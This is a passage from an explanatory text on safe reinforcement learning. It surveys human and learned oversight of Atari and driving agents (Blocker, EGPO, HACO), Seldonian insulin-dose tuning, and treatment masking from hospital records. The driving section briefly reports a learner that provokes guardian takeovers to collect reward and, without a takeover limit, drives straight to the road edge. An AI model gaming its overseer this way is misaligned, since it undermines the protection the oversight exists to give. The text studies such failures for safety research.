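To find out why the penalties kept failing, Saunders and colleagues counted how often the Pong agent with a Blocker still *attempted* a catastrophe. They varied whether the agent sampled its actions or always took the most probable one, and whether it continued learning.

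| Choice of action | Learning | Attempts per episode (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | Continues | 0.012 (0.004) |
| Most probable | Continues | 0.079 (0.017) |
| Sampled | Stopped | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | Stopped | 0 (0) |

The rate of attempts rose when the agent always took the most probable action, which suggests that random sampling was not the cause. The rate fell only when the agent stopped learning.

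Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network forgets what it learned earlier as it trains on new experience. An agent that avoids the forbidden zone stops receiving penalties for entering it. Updates from other situations can then weaken what it learned about the zone until it tries the forbidden action again. Even after the agent had mastered Pong, its probability of taking a catastrophic action ranged from $10^{-9}$ to 0.3.

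The table shows that continued learning matters, and forgetting is a plausible reason. But the table covers only Pong and doesn't rule out other kinds of training instability. Whatever the cause, an agent that keeps learning needs its Blocker permanently, just as a policy trained with a mask needs its mask.

### Why the human labour grows

The cost of oversight is the time a person spends producing enough examples to train the Blocker. Saunders and colleagues write it as

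$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}.$$

Here $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations the person has to view for each such example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives

$$0.8\times166\times120\approx15{,}900\ \text{seconds},$$

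or about 4.4 hours.

The ratio $\rho$ was low because a beginner attempts forbidden actions constantly. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid the zone and $\rho$ had risen to about 100,000. If the overseers had started with an agent at this stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days of continuous watching. Even at 0.1 seconds per observation, which the researchers treat as a lower limit for a person, it would still take two weeks to teach the Blocker one simple rule.

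This kind of oversight takes the most human time when the agent is already fairly safe. The Pong labels took little time to collect because the agent was a complete beginner, but a company would probably not put a beginner in charge of a real vehicle.

Harder games also require more human oversight, because the agent takes a long time to reach the hazards. In Montezuma's Revenge, many rooms have ledges, and walking off one is fatal. Saunders and colleagues estimate that algorithms of the time might need 100 million frames to reach all these rooms, and that a person would need at least a year to watch them. In their own three games, the catastrophes could happen from the start. Watching Road Runner until the agent reached level 2 would have increased the labour by orders of magnitude.

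They suggest several ways to reduce the time a person must spend overseeing the agent. The agent could seek out hazards early, perhaps in a simulator, which would lower $\rho$. The person could also take breaks while the agent is far from danger or in familiar territory, but a program would then have to decide when to call the person back, and it must not miss any new kind of catastrophe.

### A trained driver as guardian

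In the sources on driving, each intervention gives the agent more to learn from, because the program also records how the overseer drives out of trouble after taking over the car.

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, used a trained policy as the overseer, so it could watch every step. This expert policy gives a probability $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ to whatever action the learner proposes. If the probability is at least a threshold $\eta$, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the guardian takes over and samples an action from the expert policy. The behaviour policy, which actually drives the car during training, is therefore

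$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\pi(a\mid s)\,\mathbf{1}\{\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\ge\eta\}+\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)\,F(s),$$

where $F(s)$ is the probability that the learner proposes an action the guardian rejects.

This differs from masking, as the bedtime insulin example shows. The learner chooses the large dose, the small dose and no dose with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose an expert would choose them with probabilities 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, and $\eta$ is 0.05. The guardian rejects the large dose, so the expert decides half the time, and the resulting probabilities are 0.01, 0.75 and 0.24. Masking would have kept the odds of the small dose to no dose at three to two, but the guardian shifts them towards the expert's preference. The guardian is not a hard constraint, because nothing checks the expert's own choice, which leaves a 1% chance of the large dose.

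The threshold measures disagreement with the expert, which is only a proxy for danger. It therefore triggers a takeover when the agent tries a safe manoeuvre that the expert rarely uses, but not when the agent tries a dangerous one that the expert often uses.

Peng and colleagues prove a limit on the risk during training. Let $\epsilon$ be the highest probability, in any state, that the expert's next action is unsafe. The expected discounted number of unsafe steps is then at most

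$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K\right),$$

where $K$ is the size of the largest set of actions that the guardian accepts in any state. The proof applies the performance-difference lemma to unsafe steps instead of rewards. Its main step is short. The expert gives every accepted action a probability of at least $\eta$ but gives all unsafe actions together at most $\epsilon$, so the unsafe part of the accepted set has a size of at most $\epsilon/\eta$.

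The bound is loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.05$ and $K=1$, the bracket equals 120, so the bound on risk is 120 times the bound for the expert driving alone. The proof also assumes that the learner's action probabilities never exceed 1. This holds for a finite list of actions, but it can fail for steering and acceleration, where the policy gives probability densities.

### Keeping the learner from relying on the guardian

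A guardian that rescues the learner every time can teach it to drive badly. The learner collects the reward earned while the expert drives, so it can score well by provoking takeovers. Peng and colleagues therefore limit the expected number of takeovers:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c_t\Big]\le C.$$

Here $\hat c_t$ is 1 when the guardian takes over at time $t$ and 0 otherwise. This makes the problem a constrained Markov decision process with a limit on takeovers, set at 20 per episode. During training, the penalty for takeovers rises when the learner exceeds the limit and falls when it stays below. Another term raises the estimated value of the expert's actions during takeovers and lowers that of the learner's actions.

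When Peng and colleagues removed the limit, the learner drove straight towards the edge of the road and never reached its destination in the tests.

With the limit, the method worked well in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. Training took about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, with almost no collisions. The learner was then tested without the guardian in 50 new scenes. It reached its destination in 85% of episodes, with an average of 0.56 collisions per episode. The expert reached it in 86%, with 1.26 collisions. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common learning method, was trained with penalties for collisions and reached 68%, with 8.68 collisions. Three methods with expected-cost limits reached between 21% and 65%.

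A policy that copied recorded expert driving had the lowest collision rate, 0.13, but it reached its destination only 57% of the time and averaged 15 km/h, compared with 28 km/h for the guarded learner. A policy can therefore look safe by its collision count because it makes little progress.

Peng and colleagues also tried a hand-written rule that took control whenever the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. The success rate fell to 57%, which they attribute to the difficulty of listing every dangerous situation. They tested only one such rule, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

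The low number of training collisions does not include the expert's own collisions while it learned to drive by reinforcement learning in the simulator. Training also became more dangerous with weaker experts, which succeeded in 60% or 30% of test episodes.

In a small trial on a single road map, a person replaced the trained expert. The learner succeeded in 90% of tests after 15,000 training steps, with a total of 6.14 for safety violations during training, where 1 is roughly one collision. Two methods that limited expected violations without human help had totals of 285.1 and 452.5, but they trained for far longer, at 185,000 steps or more.

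### Real people at the steering wheel

*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) focuses on the human overseer. In its method, HACO, a person watches the simulated car with hands on a steering wheel and presses a paddle to take over whenever the situation looks dangerous or the agent gets stuck in unhelpful behaviour. The person decides this without a probability threshold, and their actions replace the agent's until they hand back control.

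The agent also receives no reward from the simulator. It learns from the takeovers by maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)+\mathcal{H}(\pi)-Q^{\text{int}}(s,a)\big].$$

The first term replaces the usual action value. Training raises it for the actions the person took and lowers it for the actions the person overrode, then spreads these values to earlier states through a Bellman equation without rewards. The entropy term $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which measures how varied the agent's choices are, encourages exploration wherever the person permits it. The last term estimates the future cost of takeovers.

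That cost depends on how much the agent's action $a_n$ differed in direction from the human action $a_h$:

$$C(s,a_n)=1-\frac{a_n^\top a_h}{\lVert a_n\rVert\,\lVert a_h\rVert}.$$

Suppose the two components of an action are steering and acceleration, and the agent chooses $(0.5,0.5)$. If the person takes over with $(0.5,0.3)$, the cost is 0.03. If the person brakes hard with $(0,-1)$, the cost is 1.71. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover.

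Li and colleagues chose this measure because people react late. By the time the person presses the paddle, the agent may already be correcting its mistake, and a fixed cost would punish the correction. With a fixed cost of 1, the agent learned to stay at the starting point and never move. But the formula compares only the direction of the actions, not their strength, so an agent that brakes far too gently incurs no cost if the person brakes hard in the same direction.

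The table compares HACO with other methods in the same simulator. The violations are collisions with vehicles or obstacles, and the third column gives the training total divided by the number of steps. HG-DAgger and IWR also let a human take over, but they train the agent to imitate the human's actions.

| Method | Training violations | Violations per 1,000 steps | Training steps | Test success | Violations per test episode |
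|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with penalties | 2,760 | 2.8 | 1,000,000 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC with a cost limit | 1,840 | 1.8 | 1,000,000 | 73% | 0.72 |
| HG-DAgger | 38 | 0.8 | 50,000 | 4% | 2.38 |
| IWR | 77 | 1.5 | 50,000 | 64% | 3.39 |
| HACO | 30 | 1.0 | 30,000 | 83% | 0.79 |

HACO reached the same success rate as SAC with penalties, with about 90 times fewer violations during training. Most of this reduction came from faster learning, since HACO's violation rate per step was still a little over a third of SAC's. The per-step comparison favours SAC, however, because SAC's average includes a long period when the agent could already drive, while HACO's covers only the start of training.

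Human oversight made training safer, but the finished HACO agent was tested without it and was no safer than the SAC agent. A human driver in the same simulator succeeded 98% of the time, with 0.16 violations per episode.

Training took about 50 minutes, and the person was in control for 8,316 of the 30,000 steps, or about 28%. The person also had to watch the remaining steps, and so had to pay attention for the full 50 minutes. Li and colleagues ran the main experiment three times, with one human subject in each.

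When people took over less often but drove for longer each time, test success fell to 40%. The agents also picked up caution from people, who usually slowed the car to rescue it. The trained agents drove slowly and often gave way at junctions, an unwanted side effect of oversight meant only to prevent accidents.

### Later methods and real vehicles

Some later methods keep the human takeover and simplify how the agent learns from it. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), first presented at a conference in 2023, tests this approach with people using gamepads, keyboards and steering wheels in three driving environments. The method moves the value estimate towards a fixed positive number for human actions and towards the matching negative number for overridden actions. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for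 Mobile Robots*, added direct imitation of the human actions and trained two real robots, one with legs and one with wheels. The two tasks were to move forward, stopping if a person jumped in front, and to follow a person at a distance. Each took no more than 15 minutes to learn, without a simulator or a reward.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *From Learning to Mastery*, used a similar method to train a real vehicle on university roads with pedestrians and cyclists. A driver could take over at any time with the wheel or pedals. They report about two hours of training, though 100,000 steps at ten per second would take nearly three. Takeovers became rarer at first, then more frequent when the researchers introduced busier traffic at around 50,000 steps. By 80,000 steps, the vehicle could complete the training route without help, and it later handled a second route. In their simulator tests,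 a human was in control for 14,800 of the 50,000 training steps. The method caused 32 violations during that training and reached 83% success.

These methods still rely on the overseer to foresee trouble. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) displays the path the car will follow over the next second if it repeats its current action, so the person can step in before the car reaches a dangerous position. The agent also learns from each correction how to act in the next few predicted states, on the assumption that the same correction would be right there too. Success was highest when the correction was applied up to four steps ahead. Further ahead, it was less like what a person would do.

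Cai and colleagues' agent succeeded in 76% of tests after 10,000 training steps in simulation, which took 12 minutes. The person supplied 2,900 of those steps. HACO reached only 11% with the same number of steps and needed 6,300 from the person, so its 83% depended on longer training. Cai and colleagues assume that the human correction is always the best action, but a tired or startled driver may not choose the best action. A one-second forecast also extends the range of locally avoidable accidents only slightly.

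Other researchers are trying to free the overseer from watching constantly. In *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025), the learner decides when to ask for help. In a small driving demonstration, the expert was a trained policy. After 2,000 steps the learner asked for help only near cones and a roadblock, and by 4,000 steps it had stopped asking. This saves labour, but an agent that stops asking has no protection against a hazard it fails to recognize.

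*UniIntervene++* (2026) returns to a learned overseer. Its intervention agent decides when to step in, what correction to make and when to return control, with a human as backup. Unlike the Atari Blocker, which stayed the same after the person left, this overseer keeps learning alongside the policy it supervises.

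## Insulin doses kept within a diabetologist's limits

A human overseer has to watch the agent at work, but a doctor can set limits in advance. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, tried this on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, published a revised version in *Science* in 2019. (This is a different group from Thomas, Luo and Ma, whose penalty formula appeared earlier.)

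People with type 1 diabetes don't produce enough insulin, the hormone that moves glucose out of the blood, so many inject a dose before each meal. If the dose is too small, glucose stays high, which does harm in the long term. Too large a dose causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low glucose, which can lead to confusion, coma and death.

### From two parameters to a range of doses

The simulated patient calculates each dose with the formula

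$$\text{dose}=\frac{\text{glucose}-\text{target}}{CF}+\frac{\text{carbohydrate}}{CR}.$$

Glucose is measured in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) and carbohydrate in grams. The carbohydrate ratio $CR$ is the number of grams that one unit of insulin covers. The correction factor $CF$ is the number of mg/dL above the target glucose that calls for one extra unit.

The right values differ from person to person. A diabetologist usually makes an educated guess and adjusts it at visits every three to six months. Some patients can't see a specialist that often, so researchers have proposed using reinforcement learning to tune the two values. Each pair of values is a policy, and the program searches for pairs with a high expected return.

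In the study, the program may never use a $CR$ outside 8.5 to 11 or a $CF$ outside 10 to 15. Suppose a patient with a glucose of 180 and a target of 120 is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate. The largest values of both parameters give the smallest dose, and the smallest values give the largest:

$$\frac{60}{15}+\frac{60}{11}\approx 9.5,\qquad \frac{60}{10}+\frac{60}{8.5}\approx 13.1.$$

Therefore, in this state, a dose of 5 or 16 units has a probability of exactly zero. The doctor specifies only two ranges, and the formula turns them into a hazard set for every combination of glucose and meal.

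| Glucose (mg/dL) | Carbohydrate (g) | Allowed doses (units) |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 60 | 9.5 to 13.1 |
| 120 | 20 | 1.8 to 2.4 |
| 80 | 60 | 1.5 to 4.4 |

The study itself used a target of 108, which raises each of these limits by about one unit.

This is a hard constraint that needs no mask. $CR$ and $CF$ have a clinical meaning, so a doctor can choose their limits directly. SafeAdapt also confined a policy's parameters to a box, but it had to compute the box because no expert can tell which weights of a neural network are safe.

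The limits also make the doses within a day depend on each other, because the same $CR$ and $CF$ apply all day. If the dose in the first row is 13.1 units, the patient must be using a $CR$ of 8.5 and a $CF$ of 10, so the snack dose in the second row has to be 2.4 units.

But the formula does not account for insulin still active from an earlier injection. If the patient eats two meals an hour apart, the formula prescribes the full carbohydrate dose for each, and no limits on $CR$ and $CF$ can forbid the second dose on the grounds that insulin from the first is still active.

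Thomas and colleagues chose the ranges themselves to represent a physician's plausible first guess, after computing how the simulated patient responded to a much wider set of values. Their experiment therefore tests what an algorithm does within such limits, not how well real diabetologists would set them.

### Why the ranges are not enough

Some policies inside the ranges are dangerous. In 300 simulated days with a $CR$ of 8.5 and a $CF$ of 10, the patient often became hypoglycaemic, while a $CR$ of 10 and a $CF$ of 12.5 were close to optimal. For the 60-gram meal above, these pairs give doses of 13.1 and 10.8 units.

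A doctor who knew which values were dangerous could narrow the ranges to exclude them, but the program would then have little left to tune. Glucose also varies so much from day to day that a few weeks of readings may not show which pair of values is better. Thomas and colleagues simulated 44,000 days for each map of how well different pairs performed, while a real patient can supply only a few months of data.

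The return already penalizes low glucose more heavily than high glucose. A reading 36 mg/dL below the target of 108 loses 0.80 points, and one 36 above it loses 0.40. However, the program has to estimate the return from data. With little data, errors in the estimate can lead it to choose a policy that makes hypoglycaemia worse, and a larger penalty doesn't remove those errors.

Thomas and colleagues therefore add a second requirement. Let $L(\theta)$ be the expected daily penalty under policy $\theta$, counting only readings below 108. The initial policy $\theta_0$ draws a new pair at random from the full ranges every day. The algorithm must choose its new policy $\theta_{\text{new}}$ so that

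$$\Pr\big(L(\theta_{\text{new}})\le L(\theta_0)\big)\ge 0.95.$$

The probability is over the data the algorithm might receive. If the algorithm ran on many separate sets of records from the same patient, at most 5% of the runs should return a policy that causes more hypoglycaemia than the initial policy. This does not mean that 95% of days will be free of hypoglycaemia. The requirement only compares the two policies, so if the initial one causes frequent hypoglycaemia, the new one may too.

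Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that satisfy such requirements *Seldonian*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user decides what counts as harm and how often the algorithm may fail to avoid it. A doctor must be able to recognize and score a bad day, but doesn't need to know which policies cause bad days.

### How the algorithm tests a change

An algorithm that compares many policies on the same data tends to pick one that looks safe by luck. The Seldonian algorithms for regression and classification avoid this by splitting the data. The 2017 regression algorithm uses 20% of the data to choose one candidate and the other 80% to test it. The candidate passes only if a cautious confidence bound on its harm, not just its average harm, meets the requirement.

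The insulin algorithm considers only 27 candidates, all fixed in advance, and doesn't split its data. Plotted with $CR$ on one axis and $CF$ on the other, the original ranges form a rectangle, and each candidate is a smaller rectangle with a quarter of the area. Each day, a patient on the new policy would use a pair of values drawn from the smaller rectangle.

The algorithm tests all 27 candidates on the same data, so it makes each test stricter. It computes 28 bounds, one for the current policy and one for each candidate, and allows each an error probability of $0.05/28$, or about 0.18%. The probability that at least one bound is wrong is at most the sum of these error probabilities, which is 5%.

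Each day of data consists of one pair of parameters and the glucose readings that followed. To estimate a candidate's low-glucose penalty, the algorithm essentially averages the penalty over the days whose pair fell inside the candidate's rectangle, which are about a quarter of all days. This is a simple form of off-policy evaluation, which estimates a new policy's value from another policy's data. Thomas and colleagues also use an approximate model of the patient to reduce the noise in the estimate. They would not trust the model to choose doses, because the settings that score best in it cause frequent hypoglycaemia.

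For $n$ days with average penalty $\bar x$ and standard deviation $s$, the upper bound is

$$\bar x+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution and depends on $n$ and the error probability. For the current policy, the algorithm subtracts the margin instead. A candidate passes if its upper bound is no higher than the current policy's lower bound.

Suppose that over 120 days the current policy has an average penalty of 0.050 with a standard deviation of 0.040. For the 30 days inside one candidate's rectangle, the average is 0.020 and the standard deviation is 0.030. The candidate passes because its upper bound, 0.037, is below the current policy's lower bound, 0.039. With the same averages from only 60 days, 15 of them inside the rectangle, the candidate's upper bound would be 0.047 and the current policy's lower bound 0.034. The candidate would then fail, even though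 its average penalty is less than half the current policy's.

The algorithm chooses the candidate with the highest estimated return among those that pass. If none passes, it returns "No Solution Found" and the doctor's original ranges stay in force, a fallback that a list of expert rules may lack.

The 95% figure is approximate because the t-distribution is accurate only if the averages are roughly normally distributed. Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm *quasi-Seldonian* for this reason. Hoeffding's inequality, a bound for quantities with a known range, would avoid the assumption, but they found that such strict methods often need too much data to be practical.

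### Results on simulated patients

The experiments used T1DMS, a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. The main simulated patient, adult#003, ate three meals a day, each of random size and at a random time.

The comparison algorithm had the same data, the same limits on $CR$ and $CF$, and the same 27 candidates. It simply chose the candidate with the highest estimated return. Thomas and colleagues ran both algorithms 200 times.

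The comparison algorithm always changed the policy, and with little data the change often led to more low blood glucose. The Seldonian algorithm never returned such a change in 200 trials. This result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%, well below the permitted 5%.

The Seldonian algorithm sometimes returned a change after only one month of data. It always returned one after five months in the 2019 version, and almost always after six months in the 2017 version. Every change increased the expected return.

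In the 2019 paper, Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on all ten adults in the simulator, with 32 trials for each. They used the same initial ranges for everyone, although these suited some patients badly. They also tried four definitions of harm, including time spent below 70 mg/dL and time spent above 180 mg/dL. The rate of harmful changes stayed well below 5% throughout.

For adult#003, every candidate either increased the time above 180 or lowered the expected return, so the Seldonian algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial when it was required not to increase that time. The comparison algorithm increased it even with a year of data.

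### What the caution costs

Caution can delay an improvement. In the 2017 version, the comparison algorithm's changes were safe at least 95% of the time once it had about 75 days of data, while the Seldonian algorithm needed 100 to 150 days before it often returned a change. In the 2019 version, both algorithms reached these points at about 75 days. A doctor using the comparison algorithm still wouldn't know that 75 days was enough for this patient.

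Until the algorithm returns a change, the patient stays on the initial policy, under which adult#003 was hypoglycaemic 1.02% of the time, or about 15 minutes a day. Gathering the data is also risky, because the patient tries random pairs from the full ranges, including some near the dangerous corner. During this period only the limits on $CR$ and $CF$ protect the patient, since the 95% requirement applies to the policy the algorithm returns. Some variation is unavoidable, because using the same pair every day would provide no evidence about any other.

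The improvement for adult#003 also came with more time above 180 mg/dL, because the requirement restricted only low glucose. When Thomas and colleagues instead started from a $CR$ of 20 to 30 and a $CF$ of 5 to 10, which caused both low and high glucose, the algorithm reduced both.

The short list of candidates probably also reduces performance somewhat, because each candidate mixes its best pair with worse ones. A longer list would make each test only moderately stricter. With plenty of data, going from 27 candidates to 1,000 would raise $t$ from about 2.9 to 3.9. The larger problem is that the rectangles would be smaller and contain fewer days. A rectangle with 1% of the area would contain about two days out of 180, too few to establish anything.

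### What the guarantee assumes about the future

The guarantee applies to one person, and only if that person's future days resemble the recorded ones. A patient who starts exercising regularly may need less insulin, and data from before the change does not reflect that. The simulations left out physical activity, and Thomas and colleagues list changes in the data as an open problem. Each patient needs a separate run with their own data, which is partly a strength because a treatment that helps a population on average may still harm some of its members.

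The requirement also limits only an average. The penalty grows with the square of the distance below 108 mg/dL, so an hour at 54 counts the same as two and a quarter hours at 72. A new policy could therefore replace many mild dips with a few dangerous ones and still pass. All expected-cost limits share this weakness, and a doctor would have to choose a steeper penalty or a different measure to avoid it.

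Repeated use weakens the guarantee further. If the algorithm runs $k$ times with a 5% error limit each time, the probability of at least one harmful change can be as high as $k\times5\%$, or 60% for monthly updates over a year. Dividing the 5% among the twelve runs would keep the overall limit at 5%, but each run would then need more data.

Thomas and colleagues present the study as a proof of principle and say the algorithm is not ready for clinical use. Before any clinical application, they recommend more realistic simulations and a better dose formula that accounts for active insulin.

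### Dose limits in recent studies

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested whether policies stay safe when the patient changes. They trained eight safe reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated patients with type 1 or type 2 diabetes, in three age groups. Policies that met their safety constraints on the training patients often broke them on new ones.

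Kwon and colleagues then added a shield that checks actions before the patient receives a recommendation. A learned model adapted to each patient predicts how glucose will change after each of the most likely doses, combined with different meals. The shield lowers the score of any action that the model predicts will take glucose too low or too high. Adding the shield increased the time glucose spent in the target range by 13–14% for two strong algorithms.

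The shield lowers a risky dose's score by only a finite amount, so the policy can still choose it. A separate rule blocks all insulin and requires carbohydrate when glucose is below 60 mg/dL. The predictive check is off between 60 and 80 mg/dL because small errors made it overreact. That range includes readings below 70, which count as hypoglycaemia, and the policy acts on them without the check.

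Other studies use simpler limits. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* discourages large doses with a penalty of 0.001 times the square of the dose. The best possible reward for a glucose reading is 0.2, so the penalty is half that reward for a dose of 10 and twice that reward for a dose of 20.

*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) builds a hard limit into the list of actions. Every three minutes, the program chooses a dose between 0 and 3.0 units for a simulated adult. This cap alone would allow 60 units an hour, so the method also imposes a short waiting period between doses. Unlike the limits on $CR$ and $CF$, which let the allowed dose grow with the meal, the cap is the same in every state.

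A hard limit can come from patient data instead of an expert. *Patient-specific deep offline artificial pancreas for blood glucose regulation* caps the infusion rate at 0.09 units per minute, or 5.4 units an hour, the highest rate recorded among the six patients in its data. The cap is the same regardless of a patient's weight, though a rate that one patient received may not be safe for a smaller person.

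## Treating rarely used treatments as forbidden in low blood pressure

Someone had to choose the insulin limits. *Identifying Distinct, Effective Treatments for Acute Hypotension with SODA-RL* (Futoma, Masood and Doshi-Velez, 2020) instead uses hospital records to determine which actions are forbidden. Its rule forbids a treatment wherever clinicians rarely gave it to similar patients, so no expert has to write a list or watch the program.

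The patients were in intensive care with hypotension, or dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually treat it with a fluid bolus (fluid given quickly into a vein) or vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels). They have no standard rule for how much of each to give, or when.

The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of patients treated at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012. Futoma and colleagues selected 10,142 stays with at least three readings of mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg and used up to the first 72 hours of each. For each hour, 89 numbers describe the patient's state, including vital signs, laboratory results and recent treatment. Four levels of fluid and five of vasopressor make 20 possible actions, including giving neither.

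### A mask taken from the records

The rule needs an estimate of the behaviour policy $\pi_{\text{beh}}(a\mid s)$, the probability that clinicians choose action $a$ in state $s$. For each state, the program finds the 100 most similar recorded states and counts how often each action occurs among them. Futoma and colleagues designed the similarity measure by hand, giving more weight to the variables that matter most for this treatment, so human judgement still affects the rule by determining which states count as similar.

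The mask then allows only actions whose estimated probability exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$:

$$\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid s)=\frac{\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{beh}}(a\mid s)>\varepsilon\}\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b\mathbf{1}\{\pi_{\text{beh}}(b\mid s)>\varepsilon\}\,\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

This is ordinary masking, with a hazard set that contains every pair at or below the threshold. Futoma and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05, which they describe as requiring at least 1, 3 or 5 of the 100 neighbours. (Read strictly, the inequality requires one more.)

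Suppose that among 100 similar patients, 62 received no treatment, 20 received a small bolus, 12 received a low vasopressor dose, 4 received both, and 2 received a high vasopressor dose. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, the mask forbids the high vasopressor dose and the 15 actions that nobody received. For one real patient, a 79-year-old two hours after admission, the mask left 14 of the 20 actions available.

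Unlike a written list, the rule always leaves each patient at least one allowed action. The 20 estimated probabilities add up to 1, so at least one must be 0.05 or higher, which is above the threshold of 0.03.

SODA-RL trains four policies at once to stay close to what clinicians do while differing from one another, so that a doctor can see several plausible strategies. It uses the reward only to evaluate the finished policies, rather than training them to maximize it. The reward is one point for each hour a patient's blood pressure is above 65 mmHg and less for lower pressures, with some allowance for patients who produce enough urine.

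### Estimating a policy's value from clinicians' decisions

Futoma and colleagues could not test these policies on patients, so they estimated the policies' value from records of patients treated by clinicians. They used *importance sampling*, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose.

Suppose clinicians give fluids with probability 0.8 and a vasopressor with probability 0.2, while a new policy reverses these numbers. Of ten recorded patients, eight received fluids and scored 0.6 on average, and two received the vasopressor and scored 0.9. Each patient's weight is the new policy's probability for the recorded treatment divided by the clinicians' probability. That is $0.2/0.8=0.25$ for fluids and $0.8/0.2=4$ for the vasopressor. The weighted average is

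$$\frac{8\times0.25\times0.6+2\times4\times0.9}{8\times0.25+2\times4}=0.84.$$

Two patients supply 80% of the total weight, so this estimate is much less reliable than an average over ten. The *effective sample size* (ESS) expresses this as a number of patients. If patient $n$ has weight $\rho_n$, then

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\big(\sum_n\rho_n\big)^2}{\sum_n\rho_n^2}=\frac{10^2}{8\times0.25^2+2\times4^2}\approx3.1.$$

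The ten records provide about as much information as three patients treated under the new policy. If the two policies were identical, every weight would be 1 and the effective sample size would be 10.

With a series of decisions, the ratios multiply. Futoma and colleagues compute a weight for every patient $n$ and hour $t$,

$$\rho_{nt}=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\frac{\pi(a_{ni}\mid s_{ni})}{\pi_{\text{beh}}(a_{ni}\mid s_{ni})},$$

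take the weighted average of the rewards in each hour, and add up the discounted averages. The weights become uneven very quickly. In the example, one decision divides the effective sample size by about 3.25. After four independent decisions of the same kind, 3,142 patients would be worth about 28, and after seven they would be worth about one. A stay of 72 hours contains up to 72 decisions, so only a policy that mostly agrees with the clinicians is possible to evaluate.

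The mask helps because it keeps very small probabilities out of the denominator. With $\varepsilon=0.03$, no single decision can multiply a patient's weight by more than about 33. Without the mask, a decision that clinicians make once in a thousand cases could multiply it by up to 1,000.

If clinicians never gave a treatment, the data contain no record of it to reweight. The records would be the same whether an untried drug would save every patient in a certain state or kill them all, so no calculation on those records can distinguish the two possibilities. A model could extrapolate from other drugs or other patients, but its answer would depend on the assumptions behind the extrapolation.

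### Results with and without the mask

Futoma and colleagues trained policies in seven settings, each with and without the mask. They discarded every policy whose effective sample size on the 3,142 test stays was below 50. The table shows the results for $\varepsilon=0.03$. Training could reward closeness to the clinicians' estimated probabilities or to the individual actions in the records.

| What training rewarded | Kept with mask | Kept without mask | Value with mask | ESS with mask |
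|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong diversity, close to probabilities | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 35.43 | 222 |
| Strong diversity, close to actions | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 34.25 | 352 |
| Weak diversity, close to probabilities | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 36.70 | 283 |
| Weak diversity, close to actions | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | – | – |
| Strong diversity only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 35.86 | 311 |
| Close to probabilities only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 36.74 | 284 |
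| Close to actions only | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 38.29 | 96 |

In total, 22 of the 28 masked policies passed the filter, compared with 2 of the 28 unmasked ones. The mask didn't guarantee a usable estimate, since all four policies in one masked setting failed the filter.

The masked policies performed about as well as the clinicians, whose average return was 37.90, though most scored slightly lower. The mask eliminated disallowed recommendations by construction, so their absence is not evidence that patients would be safer.

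The two unmasked policies that survived had the highest estimated value, 41.74, with an effective sample size of 235. Comparison with the same setting under the mask suggests that the restriction lowered the value by about six points. But these policies gave a disallowed action a probability above 1% on about 29,000 occasions, and those are the cases where the estimate is unreliable.

The effective sample size can be high even when the records contain no information about the treatment a policy would usually choose. Suppose all ten recorded patients received fluids, and a new policy gives fluids with probability 0.1 and an untried drug with probability 0.9. Every record has a weight of 0.1. Because the weights are equal, the effective sample size is 10, the maximum, and the weighted average is the clinicians' average result with fluids. That average contains no information about the drug,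 which nine patients in ten would receive under the new policy. A high effective sample size therefore supports an estimate only if the policy chooses only treatments that appear in the records, which the mask ensures.

### Is a rare treatment a dangerous one?

Futoma and colleagues give two reasons for forbidding rarely used treatments. Clinicians mostly choose among reasonable options, so they probably have a good reason for avoiding the others. And even if they don't, there is "no way to tell" from the existing data what a never-tried treatment would do. The second reason applies even if the treatment is safe, because recommending it would still be a guess.

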